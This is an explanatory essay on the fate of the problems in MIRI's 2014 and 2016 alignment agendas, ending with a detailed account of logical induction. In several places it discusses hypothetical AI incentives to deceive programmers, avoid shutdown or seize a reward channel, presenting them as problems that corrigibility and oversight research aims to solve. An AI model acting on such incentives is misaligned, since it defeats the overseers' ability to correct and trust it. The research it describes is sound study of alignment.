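# What became of the problems in MIRI's 2014 and 2016 research agendas

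## The two agendas and their twenty-three problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2017) told donors that its mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. In 2014 and 2016, its researchers published lists of open problems that they wanted solved, or at least better understood, before anyone builds such AI. The first list contains fifteen problems and the second eight, all in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals beneficial to people.

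MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for its first dozen years. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it took its present name after its 2012 annual conference, sold the conference, and from 2013 put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research. The two agendas came out of that shift toward research.

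### The 2014 agenda

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the first list, which MIRI released in December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda". A July 2016 note on the announcement, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, gives a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI chose it to distinguish the document from the second agenda, then in preparation. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals well, with the aim of aligning AI. The term at first covered everything in the 2014 document, but Issawiki's *Agent foundations* suggests that some people may now use it only for the largest part, on designing reliable agents.

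*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) starts from three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making the agent help its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. Eight of the fifteen problems concern reliability, four concern the specification of goals, and three concern tolerance of error. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately emphasized reliability because they thought it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately.

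Soares and Fallenstein began their case for early theoretical work with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features the programmers thought relevant would never have produced this solution. From cases like this, Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing alone, however extensive, cannot justify confidence in a system that searches more widely than its designers can imagine, and that designers also need to understand exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Understanding why a particular system works has to wait until it exists, but researchers can study the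 problem beforehand.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing automaton could not be a mere machine, because in chess, unlike in calculation, no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution that lays out the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the full tree, but it defines what a chess program approximates. Without it, Soares and Fallenstein argued, it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut.

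The analogy supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has often come before theory, and that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but they denied that anyone could align such systems. Much therefore depends on whether general intelligence has a counterpart to the game tree, an exact ideal that working systems approximate, and on whether knowing that ideal would help an engineer whose system was not derived from it.

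The authors chose their problems by four criteria.

- *Tractable*: the problem is concrete and allows progress now, without a working design for a smarter-than-human system.
- *Uncrowded*: few people already study it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. Program verification (proving that software meets its specification) stayed off the list for this reason, although the authors thought it crucial.
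- *Focused*: a solution would help with aligned systems in particular, more than with intelligent systems in general.
- *Unsafe to delegate to machines*: people cannot simply leave the problem to a later and more capable AI. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor. Nobody could safely ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove that incentive.

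Soares and Fallenstein applied the criteria to their own list and found that it met some better than others. They were confident that the problems were uncrowded, and thought early progress was possible, though perhaps not full solutions. On focus, they acknowledged the complaint that decision theory and logical uncertainty look like general AI theory. They replied that advances there might well help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but would make aligned ones markedly easier to build.

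### The 2016 agenda

Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI's co-founder), Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the 2016 agenda. MIRI explained in its announcement post, *New paper*, that the 2014 agenda takes no position on when and how advanced AI will arrive, while the 2016 agenda would help most if such AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two.

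In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the aim with a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not a plan to cover the land with robotic laboratories, harming the biosphere. Both plans may score well on the stated objective, and nobody knows how to write "without doing anything drastic" as a formula. Taylor and colleagues proposed making intended goals easier to specify and limiting the damage when the specification is wrong.

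The 2016 agenda requires solutions to keep working on systems far more capable than present ones, so a method does not qualify if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. The intended guarantees are of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". This standard separates the agenda from a third list published that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which covers some of the same problems but concentrates on experiments with existing systems.

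### The problems in brief

The last column of the table gives the nearest relative on the other MIRI list, where there is one.

| Agenda and topic | Problem | What it asks | Relative on the other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it and computes it? | – |
| | Ontology identification | Where in a world-model are the things that a goal refers to? | Generalizable environmental goals (rough match) |
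| 2014, decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always finds the best action available to an agent? | – |
| | Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give? | – |
| 2014, logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? | – |
| | Logical priors | With what probabilities for logical sentences should a limited reasoner start? | – |
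| 2014, Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a smarter one without predicting its every action? | – |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does, without paradox? | – |
| 2014, error tolerance | Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that the agent itself may be dangerously flawed? | Averting instrumental incentives (a part of it) |
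| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? | Averting instrumental incentives (a part of it) |
| | Domesticity | What gives an agent a safe incentive to have little impact? | Impact measures (same problem) |
| 2014, value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build models at several levels of description from sense data? | – |
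| | Ambiguity identification | Which distinctions do the training data leave open? | Inductive ambiguity identification (same problem) |
| | Operator modeling | How can a system model its operators and extract their preferences? | – |
| | Normative uncertainty | What ought one to do when unsure what one ought to do? | – |
| 2016 | Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system detect that its training data do not settle a case, and tell its operators? | Ambiguity identification |
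| | Robust human imitation | How can a system imitate people at complex and difficult tasks? | – |
| | Informed oversight | How can a system act so that its overseer can judge its performance accurately? | – |
| | Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system pursue a state of the world instead of a sensor reading? | Ontology identification |
| | Conservative concepts | How can a classifier learn concepts that leave out bizarre edge cases? | – |
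| | Impact measures | What penalty discourages side effects? | Domesticity |
| | Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has achieved a goal well enough? | – |
| | Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system lack the default incentives to deceive people and compete for resources? | Corrigibility, utility indifference |

MIRI treated domesticity and impact measures as two names for one problem, and did the same with the two entries on ambiguity, so the twenty-three entries contain at most twenty-one distinct questions. It said that world-models corresponded roughly to environmental goals. The 2014 work had mostly concerned agents without a clear boundary between themselves and their environment, while the 2016 work was to concentrate on goals about the world. Taylor and colleagues called corrigibility a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives. An agent has an instrumental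 incentive to seek something, such as money or survival, when it would help with almost any goal, and this can give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. Utility indifference also belongs under averting instrumental incentives, since the research directions listed there include ways of letting people switch an agent's objective.

The entries also differ in kind, so no single test of success fits them all. Utility indifference is nearly a yes-or-no question, the theory of counterfactuals requires an entire theory, and normative uncertainty is the only one that Soares and Fallenstein labelled philosophical instead of technical.

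### Concepts behind the problems

Both agendas describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise 0, to a certain 8, because the gamble has an expected utility of 9. The formula has no point at which a plan is good enough, so the agent picks a drastic plan that scores 9.01 over a modest one that scores 9. The problems about impact and mild optimization arise from this. The decision-theory problems concern the term P(o | a), because the formula includes no method for working out what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not take.

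*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for learning from evidence. The reasoner begins with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis, and after seeing evidence e revises the probability of each hypothesis h:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / Σₕ′ P(e | h′) · P(h′)

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal prior probability, and lands heads three times. This result is certain if the coin is two-headed and has probability 1/8 if it is fair, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

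Now suppose the coin is neither fair nor two-headed, and lands heads three times in four. The first tail eliminates the two-headed hypothesis and leaves the reasoner certain that the coin is fair. No further tosses will change its mind, because the truth was never among its hypotheses. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Many guarantees about learning depend on it. Taylor and colleagues discuss one kind of learner that classifies a case only when all its surviving hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a human. The guarantee that it makes no serious error fails if none of its original hypotheses was correct.

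Ray Solomonoff's answer, in 1964, was to consider every hypothesis a computer could express. In *Solomonoff induction*, the environment produces a sequence of bits, and the learner predicts each one from those before it. The hypotheses are all the programs that could generate such a sequence. A program n bits long gets prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule, discarding programs whose output conflicts with the data. If a computable process generates the sequence, the predictions converge on the right ones, and the total error over the infinite sequence has a finite bound that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. The method is uncomputable, so it serves as an ideal, much as the full game tree does in chess.

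*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method to choosing actions. At each step the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be its environment, weights the programs as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing this way. Soares and Fallenstein granted that the problem AIXI solves captures a large part of the problem an agent faces in an arbitrarily complex environment, but they saw two shortcomings. First, AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through an input and an output channel, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it models. Second, AIXI maximizes a reward that arrives through its input, so it could secure that reward by seizing control of the input.

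Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check, can prove about itself. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* states that a consistent formal system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Löb's theorem* states that if such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it already proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for an agent that reasons within such a system and is about to build a successor. The natural argument for trusting the successor is "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, therefore its reasoning is sound", but a formal system that can prove the second step about itself is inconsistent.

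Taylor and colleagues took their examples of recent progress from image captioning, Atari games and Go, but much of the later work on the listed problems concerns *language models*, which developers train in several stages.

In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called *gradient descent* slightly adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

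Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on *human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model tries out behaviour and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned more reward. Developers increasingly also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

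No one writes down the model's utility function at any stage. Any goals it has, if "goals" is the right word, are a by-product of these adjustments. The agents in the 2014 agenda, by contrast, have explicit goals and probabilities.

### The work from 2014 to 2024

The second agenda was an active programme for less time than the first. MIRI had assigned half of its team, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, to spend most of their time on it. By the middle of 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had left, according to a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished, and four new researchers had joined MIRI. Issawiki says that MIRI cancelled the agenda when the two left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) instead reports a "reduction in our focus". It says that the staff still thought the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them less obviously tractable than their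 other work. Tractability had been the first criterion in the 2014 agenda. Whether MIRI cancelled the 2016 agenda or only reduced its focus makes little difference to what became of the problems, since two of the three people assigned to them had left.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote for a reader who supposed that smarter-than-human AI was decades away. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, the senior staff said they now considered an early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, more likely than before, partly because the field had become visibly more exciting and better funded.

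In the same year MIRI began a different kind of research, which needed software engineers. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described it as a search for new foundations for optimization, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent and alignable from the start. Staff wrote code, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions, and kept the results private by default. Work on the 2014 problems continued, increasingly under the name *embedded agency*, the study of reasoners that are smaller than the world they model, have no sharp boundary with it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other.

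Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he judged that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Because MIRI withheld the technical details, outsiders have had little basis for judging whether the idea or its execution was at fault.

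MIRI then moved away from technical research as its main activity, and by 2024 it gave policy and communications higher priority. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a communications strategy meant to persuade policymakers and the public that the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, urgently needed to be shut down. The same issue announced that the agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in the time available. MIRI said that before deciding to part ways, its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding.

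## What would count as solving a problem on the lists

Each problem gets a verdict in two parts. The *state of the answer* grades the best published result against the problem's original wording. The *fate of the question* records what researchers did with the problem afterwards. These are graded separately because researchers may keep working on a question that nobody has answered. For example, when the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, most of its questions were still unanswered, and some of its members kept working on them.

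| Part of the verdict | Grade | Test |
|---|---|---|
| State of the answer | Solved as stated | A published answer meets every condition in the original wording, for systems that someone could build. |
| | Solved for idealized agents | An answer meets the conditions, but only for a mathematically defined reasoner with unlimited or impractically large computing power. |
| | Partly answered | A result settles a special case, or meets some conditions and fails others. |
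| | Open | No result settles even a special case. |
| Fate of the question | Continued | Researchers still work on the question in roughly its original form. |
| | Reformulated | Researchers have replaced it with a different question that they think captures the same difficulty. |
| | Absorbed into machine learning | People who train and test learning systems study it as part of their ordinary work, often under another name. |
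| | Dropped | Nobody publishes sustained work on it or on a direct successor. |

An impossibility proof also counts as an answer. The question in the box on utility indifference is whether a certain kind of utility function can exist, and a proof that none can would settle it as fully as an example would. When a question begins with "how" or "what", an impossibility proof usually rules out one approach and answers the question only in part.

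*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which Yudkowsky described progress as a similar series of steps, using the off switch as an example. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Later they realize that utility indifference is an open problem, then they solve it for agents with unbounded computing power, and much later they find a version that works with whatever machine learning techniques are in use. Yudkowsky thought that progress at the time was mainly conceptual clarity. He wrote that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress. The grades in the table don't count conceptual progress, so a problem can still be open even if people understand it far better than they did in 2014.

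### Why researchers drop unsolved problems

Researchers can drop a problem without proving it insoluble if they judge that their time would be better spent elsewhere. In a public question-and-answer session in October 2016, two MIRI researchers gave reasons they might give up on its work, most of them unrelated to whether the problems have solutions (MIRI 2016). Soares would lose confidence if he became convinced that academia and industry would do the important research anyway, or if he learned that MIRI's research path was doomed and its skills had no better use. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would probably do something else if the research were moving too slowly, steering the wider field looked too difficult, and he expected game-changing AI soon.

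MIRI also planned to pursue all the 2016 topics at once, which it described as a hedge in case some proved "unsolvable in practice". Researchers with several problems available can move to whichever one is yielding results, and the problem they leave may never get a decisive attempt.

Few people tried to solve these problems. Scott Garrabrant has estimated that over about a decade MIRI had an average of four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge. If a group that small fails to solve a problem in ten years, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, but weak evidence that it has no solution.

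### The standards in the agendas

The 2014 agenda called for a formal account of the problem that an intelligent system is meant to solve. Soares and Fallenstein said that the measure of intelligence Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 was the type of formalization they were looking for, although they thought it made too many simplifying assumptions. It scores how well an agent learns about an external environment and maximizes a reward. For naturalized induction, they wanted a counterpart for an agent inside its environment: the set of environments that could contain the agent, a prior that favours the simpler ones, and a rule for scoring the agent. Such a definition would count as an answer even if nobody could run it.

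Taylor and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2016. They required methods to keep working on far more capable systems, and they rejected those that "work in theory but are prohibitively expensive in practice". A definition that no computer can run might be enough for the 2014 agenda, but it would not meet the 2016 standard.

The difference is smaller for work in progress. Jessica Taylor, the 2016 agenda's first author, said in MIRI's question-and-answer session that its researchers cared less about computational tractability than about how to achieve a result in principle, given unlimited computing resources or extremely powerful machine learning. A method's heavy computing requirements therefore count against it as a finished solution, but not as a step towards one. Solving a problem for idealized agents can be close to complete success on the 2014 list, but leaves much of the work undone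 on the 2016 list.

### The lists as a benchmark

One could count the solved problems and treat the total as a measure of how far the theory of alignment has come. The argument for doing so rests on three premises:

1. MIRI fixed the problems in advance, so nobody could choose them to suit the results.
2. The problems are precise enough to grade.
3. Solving them would help people align advanced AI.

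Soares and Fallenstein hoped that their open problems would serve as "a guide for researchers" who wanted to start early work on alignment. MIRI did not present the lists as a benchmark, but they can still make a good one if the premises hold.

MIRI published the problems before most of the results, but the text changed after its first release. Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* covered the same six topics as the later version, but called the last one "The Value Learning Problem" instead of "Value Specification" and divided the closing discussion differently. December 2014 is therefore a safe date for the topics, but not necessarily for the exact wording of every box.

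Work had also begun on some of the problems before the list appeared, and Soares and Fallenstein already reported partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle and to utility indifference. By 2016, Taylor and colleagues wanted more from a solution to utility indifference. The agent also had to preserve its ability to accept new objectives and have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. An answer to the 2014 question could therefore fail to meet the 2016 requirements.

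MIRI chose the problems on its 2014 list partly for their tractability, so the list favours questions where MIRI expected progress. Solving them would reveal little about the parts of alignment that were left out because nobody knew where to begin.

The premise about precision is weaker, because anyone who grades some of these problems has to supply part of the standard. Two of the fifteen boxes in the 2014 agenda, on logical counterfactuals and logical priors, call for something "satisfactory". Others use words that require as much judgment, such as "reliably" in the box on smarter agents and "safely" in the one on low impact. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was not yet clear which properties of a logical prior were desirable, or which were possible. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and even whether such concepts form a natural category.

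One defence of this vagueness is that working out what a good answer would look like is part of solving the problem. In the MIRI session, Taylor described work on logical uncertainty that proceeded this way. Researchers started with a vague problem, how to reason well about uncertain mathematical statements, and turned some of their ideas into formal requirements. They proved some things possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to satisfy many of the requirements at once. This seems right as a description of theoretical research, but it lets researchers settle on requirements after learning which ones they can meet. A grader therefore has to check that the requirements fit the original question as well as that the result meets them.

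Assessments of progress depend heavily on who makes them, as Soares's own measure shows. In 2015 he named five big open problems: logical uncertainty, decision theory, naturalized induction, ontology identification and Vingean reflection. He said serious progress on any of them within five years would thrill him. In July 2016 MIRI announced "substantial progress" on the 2014 agenda, including a then-unpublished breakthrough in logical uncertainty. That October, Soares said at the MIRI session that logical induction, Garrabrant's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, was serious progress on two of the five, "maybe three".

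By that measure, MIRI had met its five-year target in about a year. But Soares gave no test for "serious progress", and he was judging his own organization's work, including a paper he had co-written. All five problems also come from the part of the 2014 agenda on reliable agents, so solving them all would still leave the agenda's seven problems about error tolerance and the specification of goals unsolved.

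### Would solutions help?

Outsiders disagreed most with the premise that solutions would help alignment. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers, four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts, assess three MIRI papers to help it decide on a grant. One paper implemented a limited form of self-trust in HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs. The other two dealt with probabilities for mathematical claims.

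Opinions of the papers' quality varied. According to MIRI, one outside reviewer called the HOL result "an important milestone". Another reviewer, quoted by Soares, found several faults in the main proof of a paper on online learning and concluded that its validity was not established, but suspected that the authors could repair it. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called that result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications of the disputed steps.

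A third reviewer thought the same paper added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. He considered neither probability paper compelling on its own. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between claims and the other gave a way to learn statistical patterns among them, but the simplest methods for each seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published.

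Reviewers also questioned whether such results, even if correct, would make AI safer. An Open Philanthropy adviser expected advanced systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and doubted that the obstacle studied in the HOL paper would matter to them. Soares replied that a heuristic probably will not work well if it approximates a method that would not work. But he agreed with another adviser that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the analogous problems, and noted that people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time.

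An adviser also objected to guarantees that hold only in the limit, as a system computes for longer and longer. The adviser observed that a system could lack the property proved in one of the probability papers and be perfectly safe, as long as it remained suitably uncertain about what it could not prove. A system with the property could still be certain of an unproved claim today, provided that more computation would eventually correct it. Soares answered that he did not see the research as a search for perfection, and that simple models help fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This explains why he valued the work, but it does not meet the objection, because people who rely on a system need to know how it behaves with the computing power it has.

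Soares had expected reviewers to judge progress on a problem separately from the problem's importance. He gave a 15% chance that Open Philanthropy's advisers would rate one of the probability papers "bad" as progress on MIRI's own agenda, and a 45% chance that they would rate it "bad" for its importance in reducing AI risk. He thought the underlying dispute was about how hard it is to align a system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of advanced AI comes first.

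In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, expressed doubts about research on the eight problems concerning reliable agents. He estimated that if this research became highly mature while relatively little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered the estimate to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account.

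Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing formal theories, including AIXI, were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason. But he had found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design a real one or fix its faults. He also thought that AI researchers would have supported the work more if it were very promising. He saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

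Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He gave Bayes, Shannon and Turing as better examples of useful basic theory, and said Bayesian justifications had proved useful in machine learning. His examples show that abstract theory can help engineers, but not that the theory MIRI wanted would help them.

Much of Dewey's remaining confidence that the work would apply to advanced AI came from the possibility that such AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. Language models still learn by gradient descent, so by his reasoning the case for the work's usefulness is weaker now than it was then. His figures do not cover corrigibility or goal specification, which he said had attracted much more interest from AI researchers.

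Some MIRI researchers did not treat the lists as something to work through. Garrabrant has said that when he and Abram Demski wrote the overview *Embedded Agency*, he started from what MIRI was already studying and tried to convey the central reason for being interested in it. He thought the real subject was agency in general, and that earlier researchers had used agents that reason by proof because they could say something about those models. He usually found the work less fruitful when he turned to AI in particular. If he is right, a result could advance the subject without answering any question on the lists.

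In 2025 a MIRI employee said, expressly as a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, that the agent foundations team seemed a "slam dunk" at the time because it had produced a great deal of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee did not say which ideas. Such wide influence would be an achievement, but researchers can adopt a team's concepts while the problems that prompted them remain open.

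## Probabilities for unproved mathematical claims

Two of the boxed problems in the 2014 agenda concern logical uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains when someone has all the relevant facts but has not worked out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated it with a closed box that has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated chain of moving parts. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty and could resolve it by looking inside. Someone who has the complete blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. That person can reduce the uncertainty only by more reasoning, since further observation would not help.

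Standard probability theory cannot represent the blueprint owner's uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

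### What the boxes ask

The agenda's ideal is a probability distribution over complete theories. A complete theory marks every sentence of a formal language as true or false, without contradiction. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that mark it true. Probabilities defined this way are *coherent*, meaning that every theorem has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out this notion in 1964.

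No limited reasoner can be fully coherent, since it would have to notice every contradiction at once. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that it could instead consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discard the assignment when it finds a contradiction. Some of the possibilities it considers will then be impossible, which is why the box is called "impossible possibilities". The problem in the box is how a limited reasoner can approximate a distribution over complete theories.

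The problem in the box on logical priors is to find a "satisfactory" set of starting probabilities that such a reasoner can approximate. Proof alone cannot supply them, because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Many complete theories therefore extend Peano arithmetic, and the prior has to divide probability among them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted these extensions to have nonzero probability as a group. This is difficult because Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who is 99% sure of each axiom, and treats them as independent, gives probability zero to all of them holding together.

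### A limit on computable priors

In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior that Soares and Fallenstein called desirable, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program can approximate it. The obstacle is Gaifman's condition that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more instances, all of which hold.

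No computer can compute a coherent prior that meets Gaifman's condition for every general claim. Such a prior gives probability 1 to each true sum, because a calculation proves it. The condition then requires probability 1 for every true generalization about sums, then for every true generalization built from those, and so on, until the prior gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

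Suppose a program produced daily estimates that converged on this prior. A sentence would then be true exactly if the program's estimate for it stayed above one half from some day on. Arithmetic can express this condition because it concerns a program's output. So one could write an arithmetical sentence which states that it does not meet the condition itself. That sentence would be true exactly if it were false, so no such program can exist.

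Sawin and Demski showed that weakening coherence does not help much. As Garrabrant and colleagues report the result, no belief state with a computable approximation can satisfy Gaifman's condition, be coherent even in a very weak sense, and also be *non-dogmatic*, meaning it never becomes certain of a sentence without a proof. Any answer to the box on logical priors therefore has to give up a property that looks desirable, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition.

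### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues started from an old argument for the laws of probability. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee that person a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow one. This standard is too strict for limited reasoners, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can always win. Garrabrant's group kept the standard but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

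"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and that price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover runs in the background, and by day n it has produced a finite list of theorems, such as everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in n characters or fewer.

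Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Each day, a trader produces an order to buy or sell shares, and the order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The program must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader doesn't have to estimate whether a sentence is true. For example, it might compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buy shares in the cheaper one and sell shares in the more expensive one.

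On each day, a trader has a net worth under every assignment of true and false that simple Boolean logic cannot rule out from the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarize this as earning unbounded profits with "finite risk tolerance". A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

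Valuing holdings this way lets traders profit from sentences that the prover will never settle. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. Once the prover outputs "A or B", every remaining assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

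### A worked example

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program proves it. These sentences are easy to list but take longer and longer to prove. Suppose also that the market prices each sentence at 50 cents.

A trader that buys one share every day will eventually gain 50 cents on each, but it does not exploit the market if the proofs fall further and further behind, because its possible losses then grow without limit. If the prover has confirmed only 10 of the sentences by day 1,000, the trader has earned $5 on those and spent $495 on shares in the other 990. As far as anyone has proved, those shares could all be worthless, which would leave the trader with a net loss of $490.

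A more patient trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects its 50-cent profit and only then buys again. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it can never be down more than 50 cents. After k proofs it is at least 0.5k − 0.5 dollars ahead, so it exploits the market. The same strategy would work at a price of 99 cents, because a gain of one cent, repeated forever, also has no upper limit. So in a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1, however long the nth proof takes.

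Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the situation of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

The main result of *Logical Induction* is a program that meets this criterion. Such a program is hard to construct because traders respond to today's prices, and those prices have to take account of how traders will respond. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and traders want to buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they want to sell. If their orders can jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price will settle the market.

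Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to be continuous in price, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

The program first merges all polynomial-time traders into one firm. It lists them as trader 1, trader 2 and so on, and admits trader k on day k. It cannot determine in advance how much a trader might lose before making a profit, so it runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales down any order that could exceed the copy's budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps the firm's total risk finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

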